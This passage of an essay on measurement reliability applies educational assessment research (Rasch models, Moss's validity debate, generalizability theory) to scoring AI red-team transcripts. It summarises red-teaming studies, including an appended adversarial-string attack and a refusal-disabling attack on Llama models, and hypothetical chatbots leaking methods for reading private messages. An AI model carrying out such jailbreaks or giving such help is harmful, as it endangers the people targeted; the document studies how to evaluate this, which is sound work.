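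Education Week's *Auditors Help Pittsburgh Make Sure Its Portfolio Assessment Measures Up* (1992) describes how the district scored its portfolios. Twenty-five teachers and three supervisors met for a week, and two of them read each portfolio. If their scores were more than a point apart, a third reader scored the portfolio independently. This happened with 8.7% of the 1,700 portfolios, and many of those disputes were about whether a pupil who had shown no evidence of writing strategies should get a low score. A red team's rubric can have the same gap. If the tester never asked the chatbot for the dangerous step, a rater needs to know whether to score that as safe or untested.

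Twenty educators and community officials watched the scoring as auditors. The district also recorded when each portfolio was read to find out whether scores differed between morning and afternoon.

Drew Gitomer of the Educational Testing Service, who advised the project, told Viadero that Pittsburgh's raters agreed because they had "spent so much more time looking at kids' writing" and working out what counted as quality. Teachers there had been doing this since 1987, through a project on assessing the arts. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from someone involved, and Pittsburgh also had only 28 scorers from one district, while Vermont had more than 160 from across the state.

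Some accounts put Pittsburgh's reliability at about .80. ASCD's *Portfolio Research* (1994), a review from an educators' association, explains that this figure is for two raters' combined scores. If two raters' scores correlate at .67, their average has a reliability of .80, though averaging doesn't make the raters agree any better. Averaging is a legitimate way to get a more reliable score, but the .80 shouldn't be compared with one-rater figures from elsewhere.

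The same review notes that researchers had hardly studied whether scores would hold up with a different group of raters, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence for training. Vermont's raters all heard the same discussions in the same place, and Pittsburgh's had years to develop a shared outlook. A second group might have agreed among themselves just as well but applied a different standard. AI evaluations have the same problem. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three specialists scored machine-written summaries of product opinions, and their average agreement rose from .70 in the first round to .86 in the second. That rise doesn't show that three other specialists would have given the summaries the same scores.

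The school evidence suggests that red-team raters will agree most when the attack goals are fixed and each has its own rubric. The rubric for gaining access to private messages, for example, could list exactly which information would let a beginner get in. Transcripts from free probing are more like Vermont's portfolios, and a few hours of training on general harm criteria probably won't be enough to get raters to agree on them.

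### Correcting for severity with the many-facet Rasch model

If some differences in severity remain after training, a statistical model can estimate them and adjust the scores. The usual choice is the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. A facet is a source of variation in the measuring procedure, such as the raters or the criteria. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the equation:

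log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives a piece of work a score of k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of a score of k − 1. The model predicts the logarithm of their ratio, which is the odds of the higher score over the lower one. θ is how much of the measured quality the work has, δ is how hard it is to score high on the criterion, λ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k.

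A higher λ means lower scores, so a severe essay marker has a high λ. But on a harm scale a higher score means more harm, so a rater like Ruth, who sees more harm than others do, has a low λ.

Suppose Ruth and Carl read the same 100 transcripts and decide whether to flag each one. Ruth flags 40 and Carl flags 20. Her odds of flagging are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and his are 20 to 80, or 0.25, so her odds are 2.67 times his. On the logarithmic scale, they differ in severity by 0.98.

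They then divide the remaining work. Ruth reads model A's transcripts and flags 30%, while Carl reads model B's and flags 20%, so model A looks worse. Ruth's odds of flagging a model A transcript are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Dividing by 2.67 gives Carl's odds, 0.16, so he would have flagged about 14% of model A's transcripts. He flagged 20% of model B's, so model A did better by the same standard.

The size of the correction depends on the share of transcripts a rater flags. It took 16 percentage points off Ruth's 30%, but would have taken off about 3 if she had flagged only 5%. The example is simpler than a real analysis because it treats all the transcripts in a set as equally harmful. The full model jointly estimates a value for each transcript, criterion and rater.

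### What the model assumes and cannot repair

The model needs overlap between raters. If Ruth and Carl had read no transcripts in common, and no other raters linked them, nobody could tell whether Ruth was severe or model A was worse. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish stress that several ratings for each output aren't enough if one group of raters has scored no outputs in common with another.

The equation also assumes that Ruth is equally severe on every transcript. If she is strict about stalking but lenient about fraud, a single correction will be wrong for both. The model also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, and that once the terms in the equation are known, one rating doesn't help predict another. A halo effect violates that last assumption, because a rater's score for tone then helps predict the same rater's score for harmful detail.

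Evaluators can check some of this. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted the model to people's ratings of machine-written summaries, compared the model's predicted scores with the actual ones, and checked that raters had used all five points on the scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain that in the Rasch tradition a poor fit is information about the raters or the questions, and researchers shouldn't just adjust the model until it fits.

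Their example is a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hate speech. The question on genocide originally had five possible answers, but the researchers who built the collection reduced them to two because the thresholds for human raters were badly calibrated. High agreement can hide a fault like this. When nine language models rated the comments, Krippendorff's alpha for the question on violence was .758, yet its answer levels did not work as an ordered scale.

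Even when the model fits, it can only correct raters relative to each other. If the whole team is too lenient, every λ is estimated against a lenient average, and the corrected failure rate is still too low. A severity correction also can't settle disagreements about which work is better. It might have helped with Vermont's 1992 mathematics scores, but it would have left most of the disagreement in the writing scores.

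### Human labels of AI output

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for its summarization research. Fifteen trained raters used seven-point scales to score summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, language models and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

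Raters often differed, with weighted kappa ranging from .31 to .50 across the four scales, although the researchers attribute these low values partly to how often raters gave a 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also showed strong central tendency, which the researchers detected by letting the thresholds in the equation differ between raters.

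The correction changed the ranking. On raw average scores, T5 did best of the language models, and its summaries ranked between the human-written ones and the copied sentences. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages might lead developers to choose the wrong system.

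The evidence that raters differed is convincing, but the evidence for the new ranking is less so. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's scores by a similar amount, as harsh raters did with the product proposals in *Too Late to Prune*. The researchers also fitted the model separately for each system, because they could not estimate a version that included the systems as a facet. Comparing systems therefore depends on the 19 separate scales being comparable, and the ranking may have changed partly because they were not. The same rater's estimated severity also varied from system to system, sometimes based on few ratings. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

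Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish make a stronger case for using the model to monitor raters. With these estimates, a project manager can identify Rater 10 and get an idea of what to discuss in training, whereas an agreement statistic would show only that something was wrong. They think AI developers need this more than testing companies do. Large testing companies use big pools of highly trained raters, many of them long-serving, so a few unusual raters make little difference. AI projects often hire temporary workers or recruit through crowdsourcing sites, and their pools may be smaller and less well trained. Even so, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish regard good scoring procedures as the first defence against rater error, with statistical correction coming afterwards.

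### Expectations and blinding

Raters may also judge a model partly by its reputation. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people, who each used one of six language models to produce an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms. Before they started, a web page introduced the model. The description was accurate for a third of them, but for another third it was of a stronger model from the same family, and for the rest it was of a weaker one.

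The descriptions changed how intelligent people thought the model was before they used it. On a seven-point scale, those who expected a stronger model rated it 5.46 on average, and those who expected a weaker one rated it 4.79. Both groups' ratings became more accurate as they worked, but the gap did not close completely. When GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric, the scores depended on which model people had actually used, not on the description.

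People's performance on the tasks also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed, but whether the model had met their expectations did. A company that asks testers for their overall impression of a new model is therefore likely to get answers influenced by its own publicity.

The experiment is less direct evidence about people who score transcripts, because its participants gave general impressions of a model they had used themselves, with no rubric for specific behaviour. A detailed rubric might leave less room for expectations to affect the scores. Still, a rater who knows that a transcript comes from a company's new, supposedly safer model has a reason to read an ambiguous reply charitably. Hiding the model's name takes little effort, and Morabito and colleagues recommend that evaluations based on people's judgments either hide it or measure what the raters expected.

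Removing model names from transcripts won't blind raters who can recognise a model from its style, such as a familiar way of refusing. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested the effect of labels on judgments of literary style by having evaluators judge the same texts without labels, with correct labels, and with the "human" and "AI" labels swapped. A red team could do the same with model names on a sample of its transcripts to find out whether the names affect scores. If scores change with the name when the text stays the same, the unblinded scores need redoing.

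## Disagreement about what should count as harm or quality

Rater training and severity corrections work best when there is a right score that raters sometimes miss. But raters who read a transcript carefully and understand it can still score it differently because they disagree about what counts as harmful.

Suppose a chatbot gives a tester part of a method for reading someone else's private messages. Carl makes an error if he shares Ruth's criterion but passes the transcript because he overlooked the chatbot's reply. In a dispute, he and Ruth hold different criteria. Ruth might flag the transcript because the chatbot gave any help at all, while Carl might read the same reply and pass the transcript because anyone could find the method with a search engine.

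The error and the dispute lower an agreement statistic in the same way, so the company has to ask the raters for their reasons to know which one occurred. If Carl overlooked the message, he'll probably change his score once Ruth points it out. If he read it and thought it harmless, he has no reason to change his score, although he might still defer to a confident colleague.

### One story, two verdicts

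In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had testers try to make a chatbot break safety rules, including one against promoting hatred. In one conversation, the chatbot wrote a story about two Asian girls overcoming discrimination, which touched on violence against Asians. One rater decided that the story probably didn't break the rule because it encouraged people to stand up to prejudice. Raters in the study disagreed about whether fiction that plays on stereotypes promotes them, so another careful rater could have said that the story definitely broke the rule.

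The raters chose from four options, which can be numbered from 1 ("definitely didn't break the rule") to 4 ("definitely broke the rule"). Scores of 2 and 4 average 3, or "probably broke the rule". If the second rater had skimmed the story and missed its ending, more raters would help, because most of them would notice the ending and pull the average back towards 2. But if the two raters disagree about fiction, the average depends on whom the company hired. Seven raters who chose 2 and three who chose 4 would average 2.6, and the reverse would average 3.4.

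Engineers should also respond differently to the two verdicts. If the story breaks the rule, they should train the chatbot to refuse such requests. If it doesn't, they shouldn't, because refusing would let down a teacher who wanted a story about overcoming prejudice. They can't tell which to do from an average score of 3.

Suppose a red team tests 80 goals and gets 8 clear failures and 8 stories like this one. The attack success rate is 10% if the rule allows the stories and 20% if it forbids them. Counting each story as half a failure gives 15%, which is wrong under either version of the rule. The company would do better to report both rates or decide how its rule applies to fiction.

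### Moss's argument for informed debate

Averaging raters' scores makes sense if each score is a slightly inaccurate measurement of the same quantity. In her 1994 article "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?", Pamela Moss, an education researcher at the University of Michigan, questioned whether judgments of complex work always fit that description. *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing* (Matters, Pitman and O'Brien, 1998) and *Theory Under Construction*, a chapter on theories of writing assessment, both summarise her argument.

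1. People who act on a score need grounds for trusting it, so that they reach a sound conclusion and treat the person fairly.
2. Agreement between independent raters provides such grounds. Each rater scores the work without knowing anything else about the person or seeing the other scores, so a match is unlikely to come from one rater's quirks.
3. Independent scoring has a cost when the work is complex. Raters who see one piece at a time can't use the rest to make sense of it. They also find it harder to agree, so programmes that insist on agreement tend to prefer standardised tests, even when complex tasks would give more useful results.
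4. Informed debate can provide grounds as well. Readers who know the case interpret each piece in the light of the whole, and defend their interpretations to one another with evidence. If a pupil's work is uneven, they try to explain why, where a formula would average it.
5. Educators already rely on this kind of debate for some of their most important decisions, such as hiring and tenure.

Moss concludes that an assessment can be valid without reliability if reliability means "consistency among independent measures", as Learning Spy's *when assessment fails* quotes her. She wanted to add another way of justifying a judgment, not to abolish reliability.

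The case for reading the whole conversation is persuasive when it is long. A rater who sees only a chatbot's last message can't tell whether it completes instructions for a dangerous method that the chatbot began giving ten messages earlier. The argument from hiring and tenure is weaker. Universities trust their committees, but they rarely ask a second committee to assess the same candidates, so they don't learn how often a second committee would choose someone else.

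### Replies to Moss

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. If it means particular statistics, such as the correlation between raters, then an assessment can be valid without it, because those statistics suit only some problems. If it means that the evidence is credible enough to support the intended conclusion, then validity requires it. A conclusion based on misleading or fraudulent evidence may be correct by luck, but it isn't valid.

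This reply concedes most of what Moss argued, but after her panel has debated a case and reached consensus, it still has to show that the consensus is credible evidence.

Brian Huot, a scholar of writing assessment, went further than Moss. He argued that agreement between raters becomes moot when teachers who know a course judge its students' writing. He also objected to treating reliability as fairness, since a consistent judgment can rest on a bad criterion. *Theory Under Construction* is sympathetic but doubts that the problem is so easily resolved, because testing programmes still demand reliability.

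Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky developed a way of certifying experienced teachers in which judges wrote interpretations of each teacher's work. The researchers considered these interpretations more useful than scores, but the certifying board needed results it could compare. So they built rubrics to turn the interpretations into numbers, and found the process contrived and somewhat arbitrary. A red team has the same difficulty if it writes a thoughtful account of a model's behaviour for a company that has to decide whether to release the model.

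Results from Queensland are more encouraging. Schools there set and marked students' work for the state's leaving certificate, and panels of teachers reviewed folios of it. Matters and colleagues, who worked for the board that ran the system, accepted much of Moss's argument but thought that when experts seek consensus, someone should measure how well they agree. In one study, two markers independently rated each of 546 folios. The reliability between markers was .94, whether or not they could consult the school's own criteria.

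So a system built on teachers' judgment can also pass the conventional test. But the result gives less support to Moss's claim about context, because markers agreed just as well when the folios came in random order from different schools, without those schools' criteria. The folios also ranged from very limited to very high achievement, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range than among borderline cases.

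### Three panels and one teaching licence

The best test of Moss's argument is her own study with Schutz, *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment* (Schutz and Moss, 2004), which examined a Connecticut trial of portfolios for licensing new teachers. The readers were experienced teachers who had trained on sample portfolios and passed a scoring test. They read each portfolio alone, then worked in pairs to agree on a score from 1 to 4, where 2 was a pass.

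Three pairs of judges independently scored a portfolio from a man who had taught 18 seventh-graders about the civil rights movement. One pair gave it a 1, another a 3 and the last a 4. In the full programme, a teacher who got a 1 would have had to repeat the assessment and do better before receiving a licence.

Both pairs noticed much the same things. Robert and Sandra, who gave the 3, acknowledged that most of the classroom discussion on video was simple question and answer, but stressed the moments when the teacher went beyond it. Charlene and Iris, who gave the 1, noticed those moments too but treated them as exceptions. They thought the teacher had impressive goals that he mostly failed to meet.

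Schutz and Moss conclude that many of the disagreements arose because readers fitted the evidence into different "stories", even though they broadly agreed on what was in the portfolio and what good teaching looks like. Schutz and Moss compare this to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, where a small dent is unimportant in the duck but becomes the rabbit's mouth. This kind of disagreement falls between error and a dispute over values, and raters of transcripts can have it too. If a chatbot gives some dangerous advice and then refuses to continue, one rater may judge that it recovered and another that it had already complied.

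Readers working in pairs rarely disagreed clearly. They had been trained to respect any differences, but they quickly adjusted to each other's way of seeing the portfolio, partly because they had little time. Agreement within a pair was therefore poor evidence that another pair would reach the same judgment.

The example shows that trained readers can debate a case in good faith, reach consensus and still give a verdict that other panels would reverse. It can't show how often panels disagree this badly. The researchers picked the portfolio because trainers had warned that it would be hard to score, and all three pairs gave a 1 to the other portfolio in the study.

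Schutz and Moss also worry about the usual remedy for low agreement, splitting a portfolio into parts and giving them to different readers, as RAND considered for Vermont. This may well make scores more reliable, but it can also hide that the whole portfolio supports two reasonable interpretations.

### "Harmful" left undefined

Anthropic's researchers encountered a similar problem in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early study of red teaming. They asked 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say offensive and harmful things. They chose not to define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective, and let the crowdworkers decide what counted. After each conversation, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

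To measure how closely other people would agree with those ratings, the researchers drew a random sample of 1,000 conversations. Half were with a model whose prompt contained examples of good behaviour, and half with a model trained on human feedback. Three reviewers read each conversation and rated the tester's success on the same scale.

Fleiss's kappa was .32 across the tester and the three reviewers. It rose to .49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and all others as failure, and to .55 when they also left out the tester's rating. They describe this as poor to fair agreement on what makes an attack successful.

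Some of the rise from .32 to .49 probably comes from how agreement was calculated and has little to do with harm. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete mismatch, and the two-way split removes that mismatch. The further rise suggests that testers judged their conversations a little differently from people who only read them. This might be because testers knew what they had been trying to achieve, but the study didn't test that explanation.

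The kappas also can't show how much of the disagreement was over standards. Reviewers supplied ratings and topic labels, which don't reveal whether two people who gave different scores had noticed different things or held different standards. Some raters may have lacked the knowledge to judge. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine would work.

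### Criteria taken from earlier work

Many researchers still don't define harm themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found only 5 that developed their own definition of harmfulness. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judging model, and 23 gave no definition.

A researcher who reuses an automated evaluator also adopts its criterion. The simplest evaluators search a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the attack as a success if they find none. Others are classifiers trained on a list of harms, or language models instructed how to judge. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear, two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody.

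Wan and colleagues ran eight such evaluators on the same responses from two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, to the 520 requests in AdvBench. One attack added a computer-generated string of text to the end of each request. The first author also labelled all 1,040 responses to this attack, using a written guideline.

| Share of responses judged harmful | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
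| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher who used only the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama-3 was the safer model, while one who used only OpenAI Moderation would conclude the opposite. The human labels showed little difference between the models, and the other six evaluators put them within one percentage point of each other.

Rival ideas of harm do not fully explain this reversal. Of the 34 Llama-3 responses that OpenAI Moderation flagged and the human annotator did not, 32 appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Flagging a refusal because it mentions a bomb is a plain error. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the annotator labelled harmful, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation. A difference in criteria is a more plausible explanation for these misses,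 because the classifier looks for an unambiguous example of what the user requested, while the annotator asked whether fake news could plausibly cause harm. The HarmBench gap between the two models could also be chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The annotator's guideline set different standards for harm depending on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if it gave steps, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news, the result had to be capable of causing harm. Both choices are reasonable, but another annotator could reasonably have counted weapon instructions as harmful only if they worked. The labels come from one person, so they are a clearly stated point of comparison but don't establish which responses were harmful.

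All eight evaluators passed 918 of the 1,040 responses and flagged 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful. As with Ruth and Carl's thousand transcripts, most of the agreement was about harmless responses.

Large differences remained whichever evaluator was used. The researchers also tried an attack that disables a model's internal tendency to refuse, and its success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than the added text's under every evaluator. The criterion matters most when two models have similar scores, as competing models often do.

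### What STAR's raters and arbitrators did

Weidinger and colleagues designed STAR to learn from disagreement. Their 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations, and two raters scored each one and briefly explained their scores. Medical professionals judged conversations on medical rules, and fact-checkers judged those on public debate. When a tester had tried to get hateful or stereotyped content about a group, the raters normally belonged to that group.

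The researchers also gave some of these conversations to raters from outside the group. Members of the group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is given as 38% and 39% in the paper's tables but 30% in its text. Members and outsiders differed clearly on hate speech (50% against about 41%), but the smaller difference on stereotypes (44% against 41%) could be due to chance.

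Group members more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the chatbot failed to challenge it. A severity correction couldn't reproduce this pattern, because the two groups differed in what they objected to, not only in how severe they were.

Weidinger and colleagues give a factual and an ethical reason for trusting group members more. People often know the stereotypes about their own group better than others do, and the people the content affects have a stronger claim to decide what is offensive. A higher rate of flagging doesn't prove either reason, and members of a group also disagree among themselves. Across all raters, Krippendorff's alpha was .50 on the four-point scale and .47 when the researchers reduced the scores to broken or not broken.

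If two raters' scores were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own score and reasons. The researchers kept all three scores. This procedure missed some important disagreements. Two raters could reach opposite verdicts without going to arbitration, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't break the rule" are only one step apart.

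Most arbitrators partly agreed with each rater and weighed their arguments. In their explanations, they identified the words that were causing disagreement. Raters differed over whether describing a stereotype "promotes" it, whether a disclaimer excuses it, and whether bull riding is a "dangerous" activity. Some blamed the tester for tricking the chatbot into a harmful response.

Almost all the evidence for arbitration is of this kind. Weidinger and colleagues show that arbitrators reasoned carefully, but they don't report how many verdicts arbitration changed or whether it raised or lowered the chatbot's failure rate.

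### If a second panel would have decided otherwise

In one STAR conversation, a user asked a chatbot to name controversial women, and it named only conservatives. The arbitrator decided that this was a coincidence because they couldn't think of a widely controversial woman who wasn't conservative. An arbitrator who could think of several might have decided otherwise.

Moss, Sutherland and colleagues (2004), in *Interrogating the Generalizability of Portfolio Assessments of Beginning Teachers*, used a test that addresses this problem. They took it from the measurement theorist Lee Cronbach and his co-authors, who asked how likely a second, independent assessment of the same kind would be to reverse the finding. Members of a panel can discuss a case as much as they like, but the two panels have to work separately.

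If a share p of qualified arbitrators would say that a conversation broke the rule, the probability that two arbitrators chosen at random will disagree is 2p(1 − p). When p is 80%, that is 32%. Two panels of three, whose members vote independently and decide by majority, would disagree 19% of the time. But when opinion is evenly divided, two panels will disagree half the time, however many members they have.

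Discussion before the vote may help if some panel members have overlooked something. It can also produce panels that agree internally but contradict each other, as the pairs in Connecticut did.

Arbitration is still useful when a second panel might disagree, because it gives the company a decision and reasons that other people can challenge. It also shows which words in the rule need attention. If most reversals involve fiction, the company can state in its rule whether stories count, and a rater who then ignores the rule is making an error that training can correct. Another company could make the opposite choice, and both could then report excellent agreement among their raters.

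## Generalizability theory and how it applies to AI models

Even if a company has settled its rules and its raters agree, its attack success rate still depends on which goals it chose, who did the testing and which run it got from the model. The company could test the chatbot again the next day to see how much runs differ, but that figure would be separate from its agreement statistic, and it still wouldn't know whether to spend its money on more raters, goals or runs.

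*The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Lee Cronbach and three co-authors, set out generalizability theory, a way to estimate several sources of variation at once. Researchers split the variation in scores into parts due to the people tested, the tasks, the raters and their combinations. They then use those parts to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with fewer raters and more tasks.

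### The universe of acceptable observations

Researchers begin by deciding which other observations they would have accepted in place of the ones they made. Cronbach and his co-authors called this set the universe of admissible observations. For California's 1989–90 science test, in which pupils rotated through five hands-on stations, it could include any task that fits the state's science curriculum and any rater trained to score it. Tasks and raters are the facets of this universe. Pupils are the object of measurement, not a facet, because the scores are meant to show differences between them.

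A pupil's universe score is the average score they would get across every acceptable combination of task and rater. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate how far observed scores are likely to be from it.

Researchers choose how broad the universe is, and their choice affects the result. Brennan (2000) points out in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* that a test developer could raise reliability by making each task a slight modification of the others, but the scores would then support a narrower conclusion. A red team could do the same by testing 80 rewordings of one request for someone's private messages. The model's failure rate might be very stable, but readers would learn little from it about how the model handles requests involving fraud or weapons.

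The mathematics treats the observed tasks and raters as random draws from the universe. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, admits that in most studies they aren't. He relies instead on exchangeability, which means that the researchers would have been just as willing to use other tasks or raters from the universe. A red team's 80 goals meet this condition if another 80 from the same source would have done as well. If staff picked the most harmful goals they could think of, the company can't use exchangeability to justify presenting the result as the failure rate for ordinary requests.

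### Splitting the variation

Shavelson and colleagues applied the theory to the scores of 120 pupils who took the California test. Three raters scored every pupil's work on all five tasks, from 0 to 4. Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every pupil did every task and every rater scored all of the work. It lets researchers treat each score as a sum of separate effects:

score = overall average + pupil + task + rater + (pupil × task) + (pupil × rater) + (task × rater) + residual

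The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions, or effects of a particular combination. The residual is everything else, including chance. Each term after the overall average has a variance component, an estimate of how much variation it contributes to a single score. Brennan lists the components for the California data.

| Source | Variance component | Share of total | When it is large |
|---|---|---|---|
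| Pupil | .298 | 29% | Some pupils do better overall |
| Task | .092 | 9% | Some tasks are harder for everyone |
| Rater | .003 | under 1% | Some raters are harsher |
| Pupil × task | .493 | 48% | Pupils rank differently on different tasks |
| Pupil × rater | .000 | 0% | Raters rank pupils differently |
| Task × rater | .002 | under 1% | Raters are harsher on some tasks than others |
| Residual | .148 | 14% | Everything else, including chance |

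Almost half the variation comes from pupils doing better or worse on particular tasks than their overall level and the tasks' difficulty would predict. A pupil might identify an unknown rock but fail to work out why fish were dying in a lake. The three named rater components are close to zero.

Researchers estimate the components with analysis of variance, which compares how much averages vary at different levels. Pupils' averages over five tasks and three raters vary partly because the pupils differ and partly by luck. With the components in the table, the variance of those averages would be .298 + .493/5 + .148/15, or about .41, of which .298 reflects differences in universe scores. Analysis of variance works backward from the observed averages, solving equations like this one for the components. Cronbach and his co-authors called a study that produces these estimates a generalizability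 study, or G study.

### Relative and absolute error

A decision study, or D study, uses the estimates to project how reliable scores would be with other numbers of tasks and raters. Averaging over more tasks or raters reduces the error they cause, so the D study divides each component that involves only tasks by the number of tasks, nₜ, and each that involves only raters by the number of raters, nᵣ. It divides components that involve both by the product nₜnᵣ.

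Which components count as error depends on the decision. If a school wants to rank its pupils, and they all do the same tasks with the same raters, a hard task doesn't matter because it lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Only the interactions with pupils can change the ranking, so the relative error variance is:

σ²(δ) = σ²(pupil × task)/nₜ + σ²(pupil × rater)/nᵣ + σ²(residual)/(nₜnᵣ)

If the school wants to know whether a pupil has reached a set standard, a hard task or a harsh rater does matter. Shavelson's example is the written test for a driving licence, which people pass or fail however well anyone else did. The absolute error variance therefore adds the remaining components:

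σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(task)/nₜ + σ²(rater)/nᵣ + σ²(task × rater)/(nₜnᵣ)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(pupil) / [σ²(pupil) + σ²(δ)]

dependability coefficient = σ²(pupil) / [σ²(pupil) + σ²(Δ)]

The generalizability coefficient is appropriate for rankings, and the dependability coefficient for absolute levels, such as a published failure rate.

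With one task and one rater, the generalizability coefficient for the California test is .298 / (.298 + .493 + .000 + .148), or .32. The table gives results for other designs. Its last column is the absolute standard error, the square root of σ²(Δ), in points on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Tasks | Raters | Generalizability | Dependability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | .32 | .29 | 0.86 |
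| 1 | 2 | .34 | .31 | 0.81 |
| 1 | Unlimited | .38 | .34 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | .48 | .45 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 3 | .73 | .70 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1 | .79 | .76 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | .82 | .80 | 0.28 |

Adding a second task improves reliability more than adding a second rater, though either change means two readings per pupil. With one task and one rater, the coefficient is .32. A second rater raises it to .34, while a second task raises it to .48. With a single task, even unlimited raters would raise it only to .38. California's design of five tasks and three raters needed 15 readings per pupil, yet it was less reliable than a design with eight tasks and one rater would have been, with only eight readings.

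Time was the obstacle to using more tasks. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that a pupil would need two and a half hours of testing, at about 15 minutes a task, to reach .80. Other tests they analysed needed even more tasks.

### Fitting the parts to an AI evaluation

Truong and Koyejo apply the theory to AI evaluations, with the model in the pupil's place. In a red-team exercise, the model × goal component is large if one chatbot helps with stalking but refuses to help with fraud, and another does the reverse. The model × rater component is large if Ruth flags one chatbot's chatty replies more often than Carl does, but they agree about a terser chatbot. The tester is another facet, with no real counterpart in California, where pupils followed written instructions at each station.

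Truong and Koyejo treat rerunning a prompt and rewording it as the same facet, the occasion. Evaluators would do better to treat them as separate facets, because repeating an identical prompt measures only how much the model's output varies by chance. A model can answer the identical prompt consistently yet change its answer when someone rephrases the question.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data to illustrate how agreement between repeated runs can overstate reliability. Three language models scored 120 written requests, using four wordings of the same rubric and five runs of each combination. With the model and wording held constant, the runs agreed closely, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of .93. But the generalizability coefficient for a single score was .74 when generalizing across models and wordings as well as runs. Averaging five runs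 raised it to .78, while averaging four scores spread over two models and two wordings raised it to .88. Because the data are simulated, the example shows how the calculation works but not how much real models vary.

If an evaluator runs each combination of model, task and rater only once, run-to-run variation can't be separated from the three-way interaction between them. Separating the two requires repeat runs that each generate new output. When Anand (2026) had language models score the same responses three times for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service relaying the requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier answer in 99.8% of the repeats. Those scores would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

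In free probing, no two models face quite the same tasks, so the tasks are nested within the models rather than crossed with them. If model A fails more often than model B, it may be less safe or it may have had harder tasks, and we can't tell which from the scores. Differences in task difficulty therefore count as error even when the company only wants to rank the models.

If the California tasks had been nested, with every pupil doing a different one, the single-score coefficient would have dropped only slightly, from .32 to .29, because the tasks were fairly similar in difficulty. Attack goals can range from a mild insult to instructions for a weapon, so nesting could lower the coefficient much more in red teaming. Shavelson explains that Cronbach and his co-authors recommended crossed designs for estimating the variance components, and he accepts nested designs for later studies. A red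 team could follow this advice by running a fixed set of goals on every model as well as probing freely.

### Transcripts and models as objects of measurement

Two raters who scored the same California task would have agreed well. Brennan shows that the correlation between their scores is approximately:

[σ²(pupil) + σ²(pupil × task)] / [σ²(pupil) + σ²(pupil × task) + σ²(pupil × rater) + σ²(residual)]

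For these data, the coefficient for the piece of work is .84, while the coefficient for the pupil, from one task and one rater, is .32. The two calculations differ only in whether the pupil × task component counts as true variance or as error. A pupil's unusual success on a task is a real feature of the work, and raters are right to notice it, but when the object of measurement is the pupil's ability in science, that success is partly luck in which task came up.

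The coefficient falls again when the object of measurement is a school. Shavelson and colleagues reanalysed test scores from eight pupils in each of 15 schools and found that differences between schools accounted for only 7% of the variation. One pupil's score on one task, from one rater, had a coefficient of .08 for ranking schools. To reach .80, the state would have needed about 100 pupils from each school doing five tasks, or 25 pupils doing ten.

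Red teams also have to choose an object of measurement. An engineer deciding whether to block a particular reply needs reliable scores for transcripts. A manager choosing between two chatbots needs reliable scores for models, and high agreement on transcripts doesn't make the model scores reliable if the transcripts all come from a few goals.

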